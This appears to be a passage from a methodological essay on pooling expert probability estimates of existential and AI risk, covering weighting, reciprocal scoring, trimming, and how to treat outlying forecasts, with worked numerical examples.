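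Early workshop data had suggested that people who offered more distinct reasons were more accurate, but giving them more weight produced one of the poorer Brier scores. Hanea and colleagues suspect that participants discussed their reasons face to face and did not bother to type them all. Weights based on the width of people's uncertainty intervals did somewhat better. Most of the 21 methods beat the simple average and the median, but in the workshop all their Brier scores were between 0.11 and 0.15 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Hanea and colleagues conclude that it is "not clear" whether weighting by such signs is worthwhile.

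The method that did best on most measures ignored differences between individuals and pushed the simple average towards 0 or 100%. This worked because the average was on the correct side of 50% for more than 84% of the questions. With the settings Hanea and colleagues used for the workshop, the same formula would turn the eight-estimate panel's mean of 10.1% into about 0.01%, the estimate of the panel's most optimistic member. Another of their methods gives more weight to estimates close to 0 or 100%, because these had tended to be more accurate. On the panel, it would give the most weight to the person who said 0.01% and the least to the person who said 50%.

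Effort is harder to interpret when questions don't resolve. Until about 40 questions had resolved in Himmelstein and colleagues' tournament, the number of forecasts a person had made, including updates, predicted their later accuracy better than their past scores did. Frequent updates on an election probably mean that someone is following the news, but frequent updates on the chance of extinction could equally mean that they have no stable view. Long comments are ambiguous too, since campaigners may write more than anyone.

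### Predicting other people's answers

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger and colleagues, proposes reciprocal scoring as a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organisers randomly divide forecasters with excellent records into separate teams and pay each team for predicting the median of the other team's forecasts. They can do this within days, even for a question about 2100. The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

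If everyone expects the other team to think hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its median is to think hard about the question. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But everyone making the same lazy guess is also an equilibrium, if everyone expects it. Karger and colleagues therefore want rules that make collusion and low effort impractical. They also advise treating the scores as "imperfect proxies", to be trusted only if they reduce noise or bias or predict real outcomes. They report that reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy scores are highly correlated on short-run questions.

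The psychologist Drazen Prelec's "surprisingly popular" method also asks people about each other, but uses the answers to find a minority who know better. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 say yes when the group predicted 75 on average. "No" got 35 votes instead of the predicted 25, so the method correctly picks "no". The people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, so they predict many "yes" votes even though they answer "no" themselves.

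Both methods can reward a shared error. Suppose a flawed study puts some risk at 20%, when a sound reading of the evidence would give 2%. In each of two teams of ten, seven people believe the study and three have found the flaw. Both teams' medians are 20%, so under reciprocal scoring anyone who predicts 20% gets a perfect score. The three who found the flaw are penalized if they report 2%, so they do best by reporting a number they know is wrong.

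Now suppose an analyst asks one of the teams whether the risk is above 12%. The seven believers say yes, but they think the study is not yet widely known and expect only 50% of the team to agree. The other three say no and expect 60% to say yes. The average prediction is 53%, but the actual share is 70%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular and the method selects it. The method wrongly treats the believers as people with inside knowledge. Prelec's justification for it assumes that people start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, which fits poorly in a field where people disagree about how to read the same evidence.

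Predictions of other people's answers may still be useful if the analyst collects them alongside each expert's own estimate. An expert who says 50% and correctly predicts a median of 2% evidently understands what the others think and disagrees anyway. One who says 50% and expects everyone else to say the same may not know the debate. The first expert's correct prediction makes ignorance a less likely explanation for the high estimate, though it doesn't show that the estimate is right.

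### When imperfect weights help

None of these substitutes measures competence accurately, but weights don't have to be accurate to be useful. Martini and Sprenger explain this with a model by Dominik Klein and Sprenger, in which several experts estimate a quantity and their errors are independent and average zero. The variance of an expert's error measures how inaccurate the expert is. If expert i's error has variance vᵢ and their estimate has weight cᵢ, the expected squared error of the weighted average is the sum of cᵢ²vᵢ. The best weights are proportional to 1/vᵢ.

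The analyst rarely knows the variances. But the weighted average still beats the simple average if the weights rank the experts correctly and no ratio between two weights is more extreme than the ideal one. It also wins if every weight lies between the equal weight and the ideal weight, even when the ranking is partly wrong. Take three experts with error variances of 1, 2 and 4:

| Weights for the best, middle and worst expert | Expected squared error |
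|---|---|
| Equal, 33% each | 0.78 |
| Ideal, 57%, 29% and 14% | 0.57 |
| Roughly right, 45%, 33% and 22% | 0.61 |
| Best expert only | 1.00 |
| Ideal weights in reverse order, 14%, 29% and 57% | 1.49 |

The rough weights achieve most of the possible improvement. Relying only on the best expert, even when correctly identified, is worse than weighting everyone equally, because no one else's errors offset that expert's own. Giving more weight to the less accurate experts nearly doubles the error.

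Martini and Sprenger also consider experts who are biased or whose errors are correlated. Unequal weights still do better than equal weights if the weighted bias is no larger than the average bias, or if the better experts' errors are less correlated with everyone else's than the worse experts' are. Suppose the best expert in the table also overestimates by 1 unit, the size of that expert's typical random error. The expected squared error becomes 0.90 with the weights that were ideal before and 0.89 with equal weights, so the unequal weights no longer do better. In existential risk, the people with the most experience of a danger may have entered the field because they were already worried about it, and they often read the same papers. Both make bias more likely among the experts who would get more weight.

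Someone also has to choose the measure of competence. Martini and Sprenger imagine an economist and a political scientist, each with an excellent record in their own subject, who forecast China's growth over 50 years. Whose record matters more depends on whether economics or politics will shape those 50 years, which is part of what the two experts disagree about. An interest group could pick whichever measure favours the answer it wants. Martini and Sprenger therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes unequal weights.

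A weak measure of competence justifies only a slight departure from equal weights. Suppose one of two experts has an error variance of 1 and the other 4, and a test identifies the better one 57% of the time, as intelligence did in the example from geopolitics. With equal weights, the expected squared error is 1.25. The analyst can minimise this error by giving the expert favoured by the test 54% of the weight, but that reduces it by less than 1%. Dropping the other expert would raise the error to 2.29.

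## Trimming extreme forecasts before pooling

Trimming requires no information about the experts. The analyst ranks their forecasts, drops some based on rank, and averages the rest. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, proposed this for forecasts that are whole probability distributions, such as an economist's probabilities for each possible rate of inflation. They wanted to correct a fault that averaging itself causes, even when every forecaster is good.

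### Why an average of forecasts is too spread out

The variance of an equally weighted linear pool is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means, so disagreement widens the pool. But when forecasters disagree, some of their errors cancel, so the centre of the pool is usually closer to the truth than the centre of a typical forecast.

Suppose five economists forecast inflation, with means of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each states a variance of 4, and they are right about their own uncertainty, so their squared errors average 4. The variance of their means is 2. For any outcome, the squared error of the group's mean equals the average squared error minus the variance of the means, so the group's mean has an expected squared error of 4 − 2 = 2. The linear pool's variance, however, is 4 + 2 = 6, which overstates the uncertainty by twice the variance of the means.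 *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends results of this kind from squared error to a large family of scoring rules.

Exterior trimming drops the forecasts with the lowest and highest means. Removing the economists who said 1% and 5% reduces the variance of the means from 2 to 0.67 and the pool's variance from 6 to 4.67, though the pool is still too wide.

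Interior trimming drops the central forecasts, which widens the pool. Jose and colleagues suggest it for forecasters who are overconfident and mostly agree, because the pool of their forecasts is too narrow. Dropping the economist who said 3% raises the pool's variance to 6.5. But the correction is weak when overconfident forecasters agree closely, which is when it is most needed, because trimming does not widen any individual forecast. Suppose the five means ran only from 2.8% to 3.2% and each economist stated a variance of 1 when 4 would be right. The pool's variance would be 1.02, and keeping only the two outermost forecasts would raise it to 1.04.

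The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) lists three things that affect a linear pool's calibration: the number of forecasts, how overconfident they are and how much they disagree. Overconfidence and disagreement have opposite effects on calibration, so an analyst has to know which effect is larger before deciding which forecasts to trim. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts*, models forecasters who are both overconfident and too closely fitted to past data. In that model, the average's prediction intervals contain the outcome too often and the median's too rarely, so a partly trimmed average, which lies between the two, works best.

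### Whole forecasts or single probabilities

Trimming by means removes an expert's entire forecast. Jose and colleagues also describe trimming by cumulative probabilities, the probabilities that the outcome is at or below a given value. At each value, the analyst drops the highest and lowest of these probabilities, so an expert's forecast can be used at some values and not at others.

Suppose three experts forecast deaths in an epidemic:

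| Expert | Chance of at most 1 million deaths | Chance of at most 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% | 90% |
| Ben | 60% | 99% |
| Cleo | 70% | 80% |

If Cleo's forecast has the highest mean and Ben's the lowest, exterior trimming by means leaves only Ada's forecast of 50% and 90%. Trimming value by value keeps the middle figure in each column, Ben's 60% and Ada's 90%. Cleo is the most optimistic expert about the smaller threshold and the most pessimistic about the larger one, so a single ranking of the experts can't capture her position on both.

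The distinction disappears for extinction, because both methods put the experts' single probabilities in the same order.

### Tests on forecasts with known outcomes

Jose and colleagues tested trimming on two Surveys of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and the European Central Bank. Economists in these surveys state probabilities for ranges of inflation, growth and, in Europe, unemployment. Trimmed pools could outperform the linear pool in both surveys. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020) reports that, in the American survey, exterior trimming helped with inflation, where the forecasts were underconfident, and interior trimming helped with growth, where they were overconfident. An analyst would have needed past outcomes to know which to use.

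Taylor and Meng (2023) returned to both surveys in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, with data up to 2023. They used the first 12 or 13 quarters of each series to choose how much to trim, then tested that choice on later quarters, updating it as they went.

| Series | Quarters | Median number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| US growth | 168 | 32 |
| US inflation | 221 | 34 |
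| European growth, inflation and unemployment | 100 each | About 51 |

Exterior trimming with "angular" averaging gave the best results overall. Angular averaging is a compromise between averaging the experts' probabilities and averaging their quantiles. Without trimming, it beat the linear pool by only 0.3% across the five series, so the choice of average had little effect on these data. The 168 quarters of growth forecasts also cover only 42 outcomes, because economists forecast the same calendar-year figure in all four quarters.

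Taylor and Meng's larger test used forecasts of weekly Covid deaths in the United States as a whole, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Research teams had submitted the forecasts to a public hub, whose curators had already removed clearly unrealistic ones. The table shows how much each method improved on the linear pool's score over 74 weeks.

| Method | All 52 series | US total only |
|---|---|---|
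| Exterior trimming by means | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Weights based on teams' past accuracy | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Median | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Interior trimming by means | −0.9% | −0.2% |

Exterior trimming did slightly better across all the series than weighting teams by their track records, without using those records. This is encouraging for existential risk forecasting, where nobody has a track record. But the method still used data on past deaths to choose what share of forecasts to drop.

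Forecasts of financial losses are more like forecasts of catastrophic risk, and the evidence from them supports the opposite conclusion. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) combined 90 methods of estimating how bad the worst losses on the FTSE 100 share index would be. At each of 1,800 dates, the researchers chose the amount of trimming that had worked best so far. When they allowed trimming of only the most severe forecasts, the best amount was close to zero. When they allowed trimming of only the mildest, dropping some helped, and the best amount grew over time, because the forecasts had generally not been extreme enough.

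### Trimming the eight-estimate panel

The next table shows the effect of dropping equal numbers of estimates from each end of the panel. The last two columns give the results of treating the remaining estimates as a prior set and applying the maxmin rule to the precaution from the first section, which is worth taking if the probability exceeds 12%.

| Dropped from each end | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Lower and upper probability | Precaution under maxmin? |
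|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 1.4% | 0.01% and 50% | Yes |
| One | 5.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% and 20% | Yes |
| Two | 2.6% | 1.7% | 0.4% and 6% | No |
| Three | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1% and 3% | No |

With three dropped from each end, only the middle two estimates remain, and their mean is the panel's median.

Trimming removes the same number of estimates from each end, but the first step halves the panel's mean. The two dropped estimates, 0.01% and 50%, average 25%, far above the full panel's mean of 10.1%. An estimate can be at most 10.1 percentage points below that mean, but it could be nearly 90 points above it. Most panels on unlikely catastrophes have many low estimates and a few high ones, so symmetric trimming will usually lower their mean.

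Trimming moves the geometric mean of odds slightly upwards instead, because this mean depends on ratios. The odds of the lowest estimate are about 145 times smaller than the pooled odds, and those of the highest are 69 times larger, so the optimist has more influence. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a simpler example with one expert at 0.1% and another at 50%. The linear pool is about 25% and the geometric pool about 3%. The lower figure is sensible if the first expert is well calibrated, since 0.1% then reflects strong evidence and 50% reflects none. Nobody has established that calibration for existential risk, and trimming at least stops one very confident optimist from controlling the result.

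Interior trimming would reverse the decision based on the mean. Removing the two central estimates, 1% and 3%, raises the mean to 12.8%, just enough to justify the precaution. An analyst who thinks the panel is overconfident could therefore recommend the precaution, while one who thinks it is underconfident would reject it.

Even an analyst who knew the pool was underconfident would not know whether to raise or lower it. For a yes-or-no event, an underconfident pool is too close to the base rate, the probability the experts would have given before seeing their own evidence. Suppose all eight experts started from 1% and each then learned something the others did not know. Each expert's evidence multiplied the starting odds by some factor, and applying all eight factors together gives a combined probability of about 16%. The mean of 10.1% is then too low, and exterior trimming lowers it further.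 If they had started from 2%, the same eight estimates would combine to 0.14%, so the mean would be too high and trimming would move it in the right direction. Real experts share much of their evidence, so neither figure is a serious estimate of the risk. In the surveys of economists, the direction can be determined from past data, but for extinction it depends on a base rate that the experts also dispute.

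### Trimming in published risk estimates

In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) published an estimate of the risk that someone in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. Eight forecasters with good track records gave estimates from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts (one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death). The group pooled these using the geometric mean of odds, which came to 3.1 micromorts with all eight estimates and 24 without the highest and lowest. It adopted the second figure "given the extremity of outliers".

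Here trimming raised the estimate almost eightfold, because the lowest forecast was many times smaller than the others. The group's views changed relatively little over seven months of war. In March, it put the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London at 0.01% over one month. In its October update, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance at 0.02% over the next one to three months. Samotsvety helpfully published the untrimmed figure, though only in a footnote.

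Recent work on AI risk mostly limits outliers with medians, and does so inconsistently. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts how much AI would help criminals at each step of a cyberattack. They summarise the first-round answers with medians to reduce the influence of outliers on the discussion that follows, but they do not trim any experts from the final calculation. That calculation is a simulation that repeatedly picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and uses that person's revised estimates throughout, which amounts to an equally weighted linear pool. An expert with extreme estimates therefore has little effect on the summary the group discusses but has the same weight as every other expert in the final result. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably still underestimates the total when rare, enormous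 losses matter most, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), reported means, even though some experts had interpreted the questions differently from others. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which replaces the human panel with language models, uses the mean for single values and the median for skewed distributions. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the researchers looked at odd answers individually and found one expert who had apparently ignored the baseline and given a figure three times lower. Asking that expert about the answer would be better than trimming, which removes a mistake only if it falls at one end of the range.

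The XPT's headline figures are also medians, and a median is exterior trimming taken as far as it can go. A decision-maker who builds a set of priors for extinction from the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6% has already excluded every estimate above or below its group's median, perhaps without noticing.

### Trimming the set instead of the pool

As the panel's table shows, the maxmin rule stops recommending the precaution once trimming removes two estimates from each end. Removing the two most optimistic experts doesn't affect this result, so for this decision symmetric trimming has the same effect as removing only the two most worried experts.

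Samotsvety's forecasts show how differently trimming can affect a pool and a set. Samotsvety assumed that a reader had 50 years left to live, so 24 micromorts equal an expected loss of about 10 hours of life. Suppose leaving London for the month would remove the risk but be as bad for someone as losing 36 hours. Under either pool, the person stays, since the expected loss is about 1.4 hours with all eight forecasts and 10 hours with the six left after trimming. Under the maxmin rule, the highest forecast implies a loss of 49 hours, so the person leaves. After trimming, the highest remaining forecast is 61 micromorts, or about 27 hours, and the person stays. Trimming therefore changed the pooled estimate by a factor of eight without affecting the choice, but reversed the choice under maxmin even though it lowered the highest forecast by less than half.

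The evidence for trimming pools offers little support for trimming a set of priors. Exterior trimming corrects the excess spread that comes from mixing distributions with different means, but a set of priors does not mix them, and its width is meant to record the disagreement. Better scores for a trimmed pool also don't show that the dropped forecasts were wrong, because the pool improves through the way the remaining forecasts combine. A different economist may give the most extreme forecast each quarter, and someone whose forecast is dropped may be as accurate as anyone else. An extreme forecast may even come from an informed minority, which *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) tries to detect from the skew of the whole panel.

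*Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* provides the closest evidence on trimming endpoints. It reanalysed two earlier experiments on overconfidence, in which people gave ranges for unknown quantities, and compared ways of merging those ranges. One method, enveloping, takes the lowest low end and the highest high end, much as an untrimmed prior set does. All the methods reduced miscalibration to some extent, but taking the lower quartile of the low ends and the upper quartile of the high ends gave the best balance of accuracy and informativeness. This supports moderate trimming when the aim is a range that usually contains the answer but is narrow enough to be useful.

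The quartile rule gives no clear decision for the panel. One common definition of the upper quartile takes the median of the top four estimates, which is 13%. Another, used by many spreadsheets, interpolates and gives 9.5%. The threshold for the precaution lies between these two values.

The experiments also had true values to check against. Nobody observes the true probability of an event, so an analyst could test a trimmed set of probabilities only on many events at once. Suppose experts had assessed 100 independent possible disasters, and trimming had given each an upper probability of 6%. If that limit were correct, the chance of more than ten disasters happening would be below 4%, so eleven would be good evidence that trimming had gone too far. But even if the true probability of each were 12%, twice the limit, the chance of seeing at least eleven would be only about two in three. No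 such collection of assessed and resolved disasters exists for existential risk.

A better argument for trimming a set, independent of calibration, is that it makes the number of people who hold each view matter. If the analyst drops the top and bottom tenth of estimates, an estimate can determine the upper probability only if more than a tenth of the panel gives that figure or a higher one. This stops the set from widening without limit as the panel grows and prevents one careless answer from determining policy.

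The drawback of trimming is that the set then depends on who was invited. Suppose the analyst drops an eighth of the estimates from each end, which for a panel of eight means one estimate from each end. Dropping the highest estimate, 50%, leaves an upper probability of 20%, and the precaution is worth taking under the maxmin rule. Then eight more experts join from a single sceptical research group, and all of them estimate 0.1%. An eighth of 16 is two, so the analyst now drops both the 50% and the 20%. The upper probability falls to 6% and the precaution is no longer worth taking, although the new experts may have only repeated an argument that the first eight had already considered.

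## Are outlying estimates errors or warnings?

Trimming removes an estimate because of its rank, regardless of the expert's reasons for giving it. This loses little if most extreme estimates, high or low, are mistakes, but it discards some of the panel's best information if many of them are well informed.

### Trouble with small probabilities

Few people ever have to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance, and their answers can depend heavily on the question's format. In the XPT's companion survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when respondents were asked for odds instead of percentages. Before giving odds, they saw examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. The two medians are so far apart that they probably don't both reflect settled beliefs.

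Specialists also have trouble expressing probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who marked probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus on a horizontal line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They disliked the scale, which gave them very little guidance, and when they put several marks on one line, they seemed to space them for appearance. On a ten-centimetre line, the four lowest estimates on the eight-estimate panel would all lie within a millimetre of zero, so anyone who spaced them out neatly would report probabilities that were far too high.

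Very low answers are no more trustworthy than very high ones. Among the XPT's 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some forecasters answered exactly zero. A typing error can also produce a low outlier. Someone who means a probability of 0.01 but types "0.01" into a box that expects a percentage has reported a hundredth of what they meant.

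Even without slips, the most extreme of several honest estimates tends to be wrong. Suppose eight equally good experts estimate the same probability, and their errors are random, typically a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will then typically be about 26 times too high and the lowest about 26 times too low. Economists call the equivalent problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that rational bidders adjust their bids for this. The maxmin rule uses the most extreme estimate without any such adjustment.

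An apparent fault in how people answer can improve a forecast. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) reports that experts, experienced forecasters and laypeople have all often given positive probabilities to near-impossible events. Forecasters in the study answered on a logarithmic scale, which made their forecasts very wide. This moved some of the probability from small values to much larger ones, which turned out to be right. The study had few targets, so this may have been luck, but trimming the upper tail would have made those forecasts worse.

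### Credit for a lucky call

Experts with extreme views are sometimes taken seriously because they once foresaw something that nobody else did. *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010), argues that such a success may be a sign of poor judgement. The paper derives this from a formal model and illustrates it with two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey.

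Suppose, for example, that 90 of 100 forecasters are careful, and each has a 10% chance of predicting a surge in inflation when one is coming. The other ten are reckless and predict a surge half the time, whatever the evidence. When a surge comes, about nine careful forecasters and five reckless ones will have predicted it, so reckless people make up 10% of the forecasters but 36% of those who were right. About 74% of those who also predict a second surge are reckless.

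*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that, in a survey of quarterly interest rate and inflation forecasts over three years, the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 trousers. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

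A critical post on the blog Daily Speculations adds details of the design. The forecasts ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and a forecast or outcome was extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. If the average prediction for inflation was 2.5%, a forecast above 3% was extreme. Denrell and Fang calculated how often each forecaster had made an extreme prediction when the outcome was extreme. This share correlated at 0.53 with the forecaster's average error. The post's objections are that people who often stray from the average will have larger errors anyway, and that three years is a short period.

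The first objection mostly restates the finding, since frequently making outlying forecasts produces both the hits and the misses. The short period is a better reason for caution. So is the use of average error to measure skill, because it treats a missed disaster like any other miss of the same size. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues that the usual forecasting scores penalise people too little for ignoring rare, extreme events and give little reward for foreseeing them. An economist who is wrong about most quarters but right about the one crash could be worth listening to, though Denrell and Fang's results suggest that it is hard to distinguish such an economist from a reckless one.

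For existential risk, their work is mainly a reason not to trust someone's estimate of extinction just because they once predicted a financial crisis or a pandemic. It does not show that an expert who puts the probability of extinction at 50% is reckless, because nobody has yet had the chance to be right or wrong about an extinction.

### A floor under very low estimates

Some extreme estimates come from calculations, which can be wrong in ways that the calculated figure doesn't reflect. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

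P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts some risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds about one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's figure would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (a particle accelerator near Geneva) below 10⁻⁴⁰. On the same two assumptions about flaws, the chance of disaster would still be about one in a million.

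A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine the safety case for an earlier collider at Brookhaven in New York. One analysis estimated a chance of less than two in a billion per year that the collider would create a kind of matter that could consume the Earth, but the argument had about 30 steps. A one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

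The flaw in the Brookhaven case was that it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. That is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if the planet had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this when the collider had been running for five years, and their new limit on the risk, one in a trillion per year, was lower than the old one. So a flawed argument for safety doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is real. The hardest number in the formula to estimate is P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider.

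Ord and colleagues argue that when a report puts a risk close to zero, a flaw in the report more likely means that the risk is higher than reported, not lower, because almost any other figure is higher. They add that the same reasoning would lower an extremely high estimate. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes it more reliable, because both arguments would have to fail before the conclusion lost their support.

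On the eight-estimate panel, the correction changes the lowest estimate proportionally much more than the highest. Suppose each of these estimates rests on an argument with a 10% chance of being flawed, and that the best guess if the argument is flawed is the panel's median of 2%. The 0.01% estimate rises to 0.21%, which is 21 times higher, while the 50% estimate falls only to about 45%. The high estimate would drop below the 12% that justifies the precaution only if its argument had more than a 79% chance of being flawed. This assumes that the experts reported the results of their arguments. If they had already allowed for their own mistakes, correcting their estimates again would count the same doubt twice.

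### Dissent that survives discussion

An outlying estimate may also reflect real knowledge. In January 1986, engineers warned that the space shuttle *Challenger* was unsafe to launch in cold weather. NASA launched it anyway, and seven people died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares their warning with warnings about AI, and argues that when the possible harm is large enough, people should set a low bar for taking a warning seriously. It acknowledges that the evidence about AI is less objective, but points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials either.

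The best case for keeping an outlier is an example like *Challenger*, where the engineers who warned against launching had identified a specific mechanism, rubber seals that stiffened in the cold, and had studied it more closely than the people who overruled them. But we can't tell from one example how often such warnings are right, because people remember the ignored warnings that came true and forget the others.

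The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project on AI risk, described in the first section, examined disagreement that nobody could attribute to a careless mistake. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

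The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, which still left the medians a factor of about 167 apart. Even this small movement was partly due to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

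Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which is evidence against ignorance as the cause of their disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species had led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

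We cannot tell from this who is right. Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality. When a disagreement persists, at least one of those conditions must have failed. In this project, the different starting assumptions are an obvious possible cause, and discussing the evidence may not remove them, however long the discussion lasts.

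Views can also persist for social reasons. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, which is sensible. But 11 people who take cues from one another and came through the same network provide much less confirmation than 11 who reached their views separately.

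The XPT gives another reason to doubt the high estimates. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. They take this as support for the confirmation-seeking described in the first section. But anyone who expects danger decades from now would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

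The low estimates also have a problem, which follows from the formula in *Probing the Improbable*. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance that the concerned group's 20% is right, because 0.6% of 20% is already 0.12%. That is a lot of confidence in one's own side after eight weeks of failing to persuade the other. A concerned participant who gave the sceptics an even chance of being right would still put the risk at about 10%.

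### Careless or considered?

A decision-maker can at least find out whether an outlying estimate is a slip. Call an estimate careless if the expert misread the question, made a typing error or picked a number without thinking, and considered if it reflects what the expert believes after some thought. Suppose that 10% of the estimates on panels like this are careless. Suppose also that 30% of careless estimates are 50% or higher, partly because people say "50%" when they have no idea, but only 5% of considered ones are. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an estimate this high is careless is

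(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.40

The extreme value has raised the chance that the estimate was careless from 10% to 40%. This is a good reason to go back to the expert, but not to drop the estimate, which is probably still the result of careful thought.

Now the analyst asks the question again a few weeks later. Suppose an expert whose first estimate was considered gives roughly the same answer 90% of the time, and one whose estimate was careless does so 20% of the time. The analyst also asks for a written rationale and has other experts check it for plain mistakes. Suppose 70% of considered estimates and 10% of careless ones pass. Treating the two checks as independent gives these results:

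| What the analyst learns | Chance that the 50% was careless |
|---|---|
| Only the estimate | 40% |
| The expert gives a very different answer the second time | 84% |
| The expert repeats the estimate | 13% |
| The expert repeats it, but the rationale fails | 31% |
| The expert repeats it, and the rationale passes | 2% |

When the answer changes, the analyst can use the new one and doesn't need to remove the expert.

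The first check is weaker if careless experts remember their first answer or are too proud to change it. They might then repeat it 70% of the time, and repetition would lower the chance that an expert was careless only from 40% to 34%. Changing the format would make memory less of a problem, but the public survey shows that switching from percentages to odds can itself change answers enormously. An analyst who switches formats should do so for the whole panel and compare the outlier's change with everyone else's.

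Better follow-up questions can show why an expert gave an estimate of 50%. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and that it won't. An expert who calls both weak probably means "I don't know", while one who calls both strong has weighed conflicting evidence.

The rationale can also show where the disagreement lies. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. If an outlying expert differs from the panel only in how they define the event, their estimate is for a different event and does not belong in the set. In the follow-up project, "existential catastrophe" included a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive for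 a million years. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary largely shared the concerned group's probabilities for extremely bad outcomes, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. A set of priors is meant to preserve factual and causal disagreements.

The analyst should apply these checks to all eight experts. A careless estimate of 2% looks ordinary, and an analyst who questions only the extremes will find careless estimates only there, which narrows the set even if they are equally common in the middle. Passing the checks is also not evidence that an estimate is accurate. Both groups in the follow-up project would have passed easily, yet their estimates differed by a factor of 167.

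### What a mistake costs

Suppose the panel member who said 20% has withdrawn, so the maxmin rule recommends the precaution only if the 50% estimate is kept. The precaution costs 6 units and halves a loss of 100. If the true probability is 50%, dropping the estimate raises the expected loss from 31 to 50 units, an increase of 19. If the true probability is 2%, keeping the estimate raises the expected loss from 2 to 7 units, an increase of 5.

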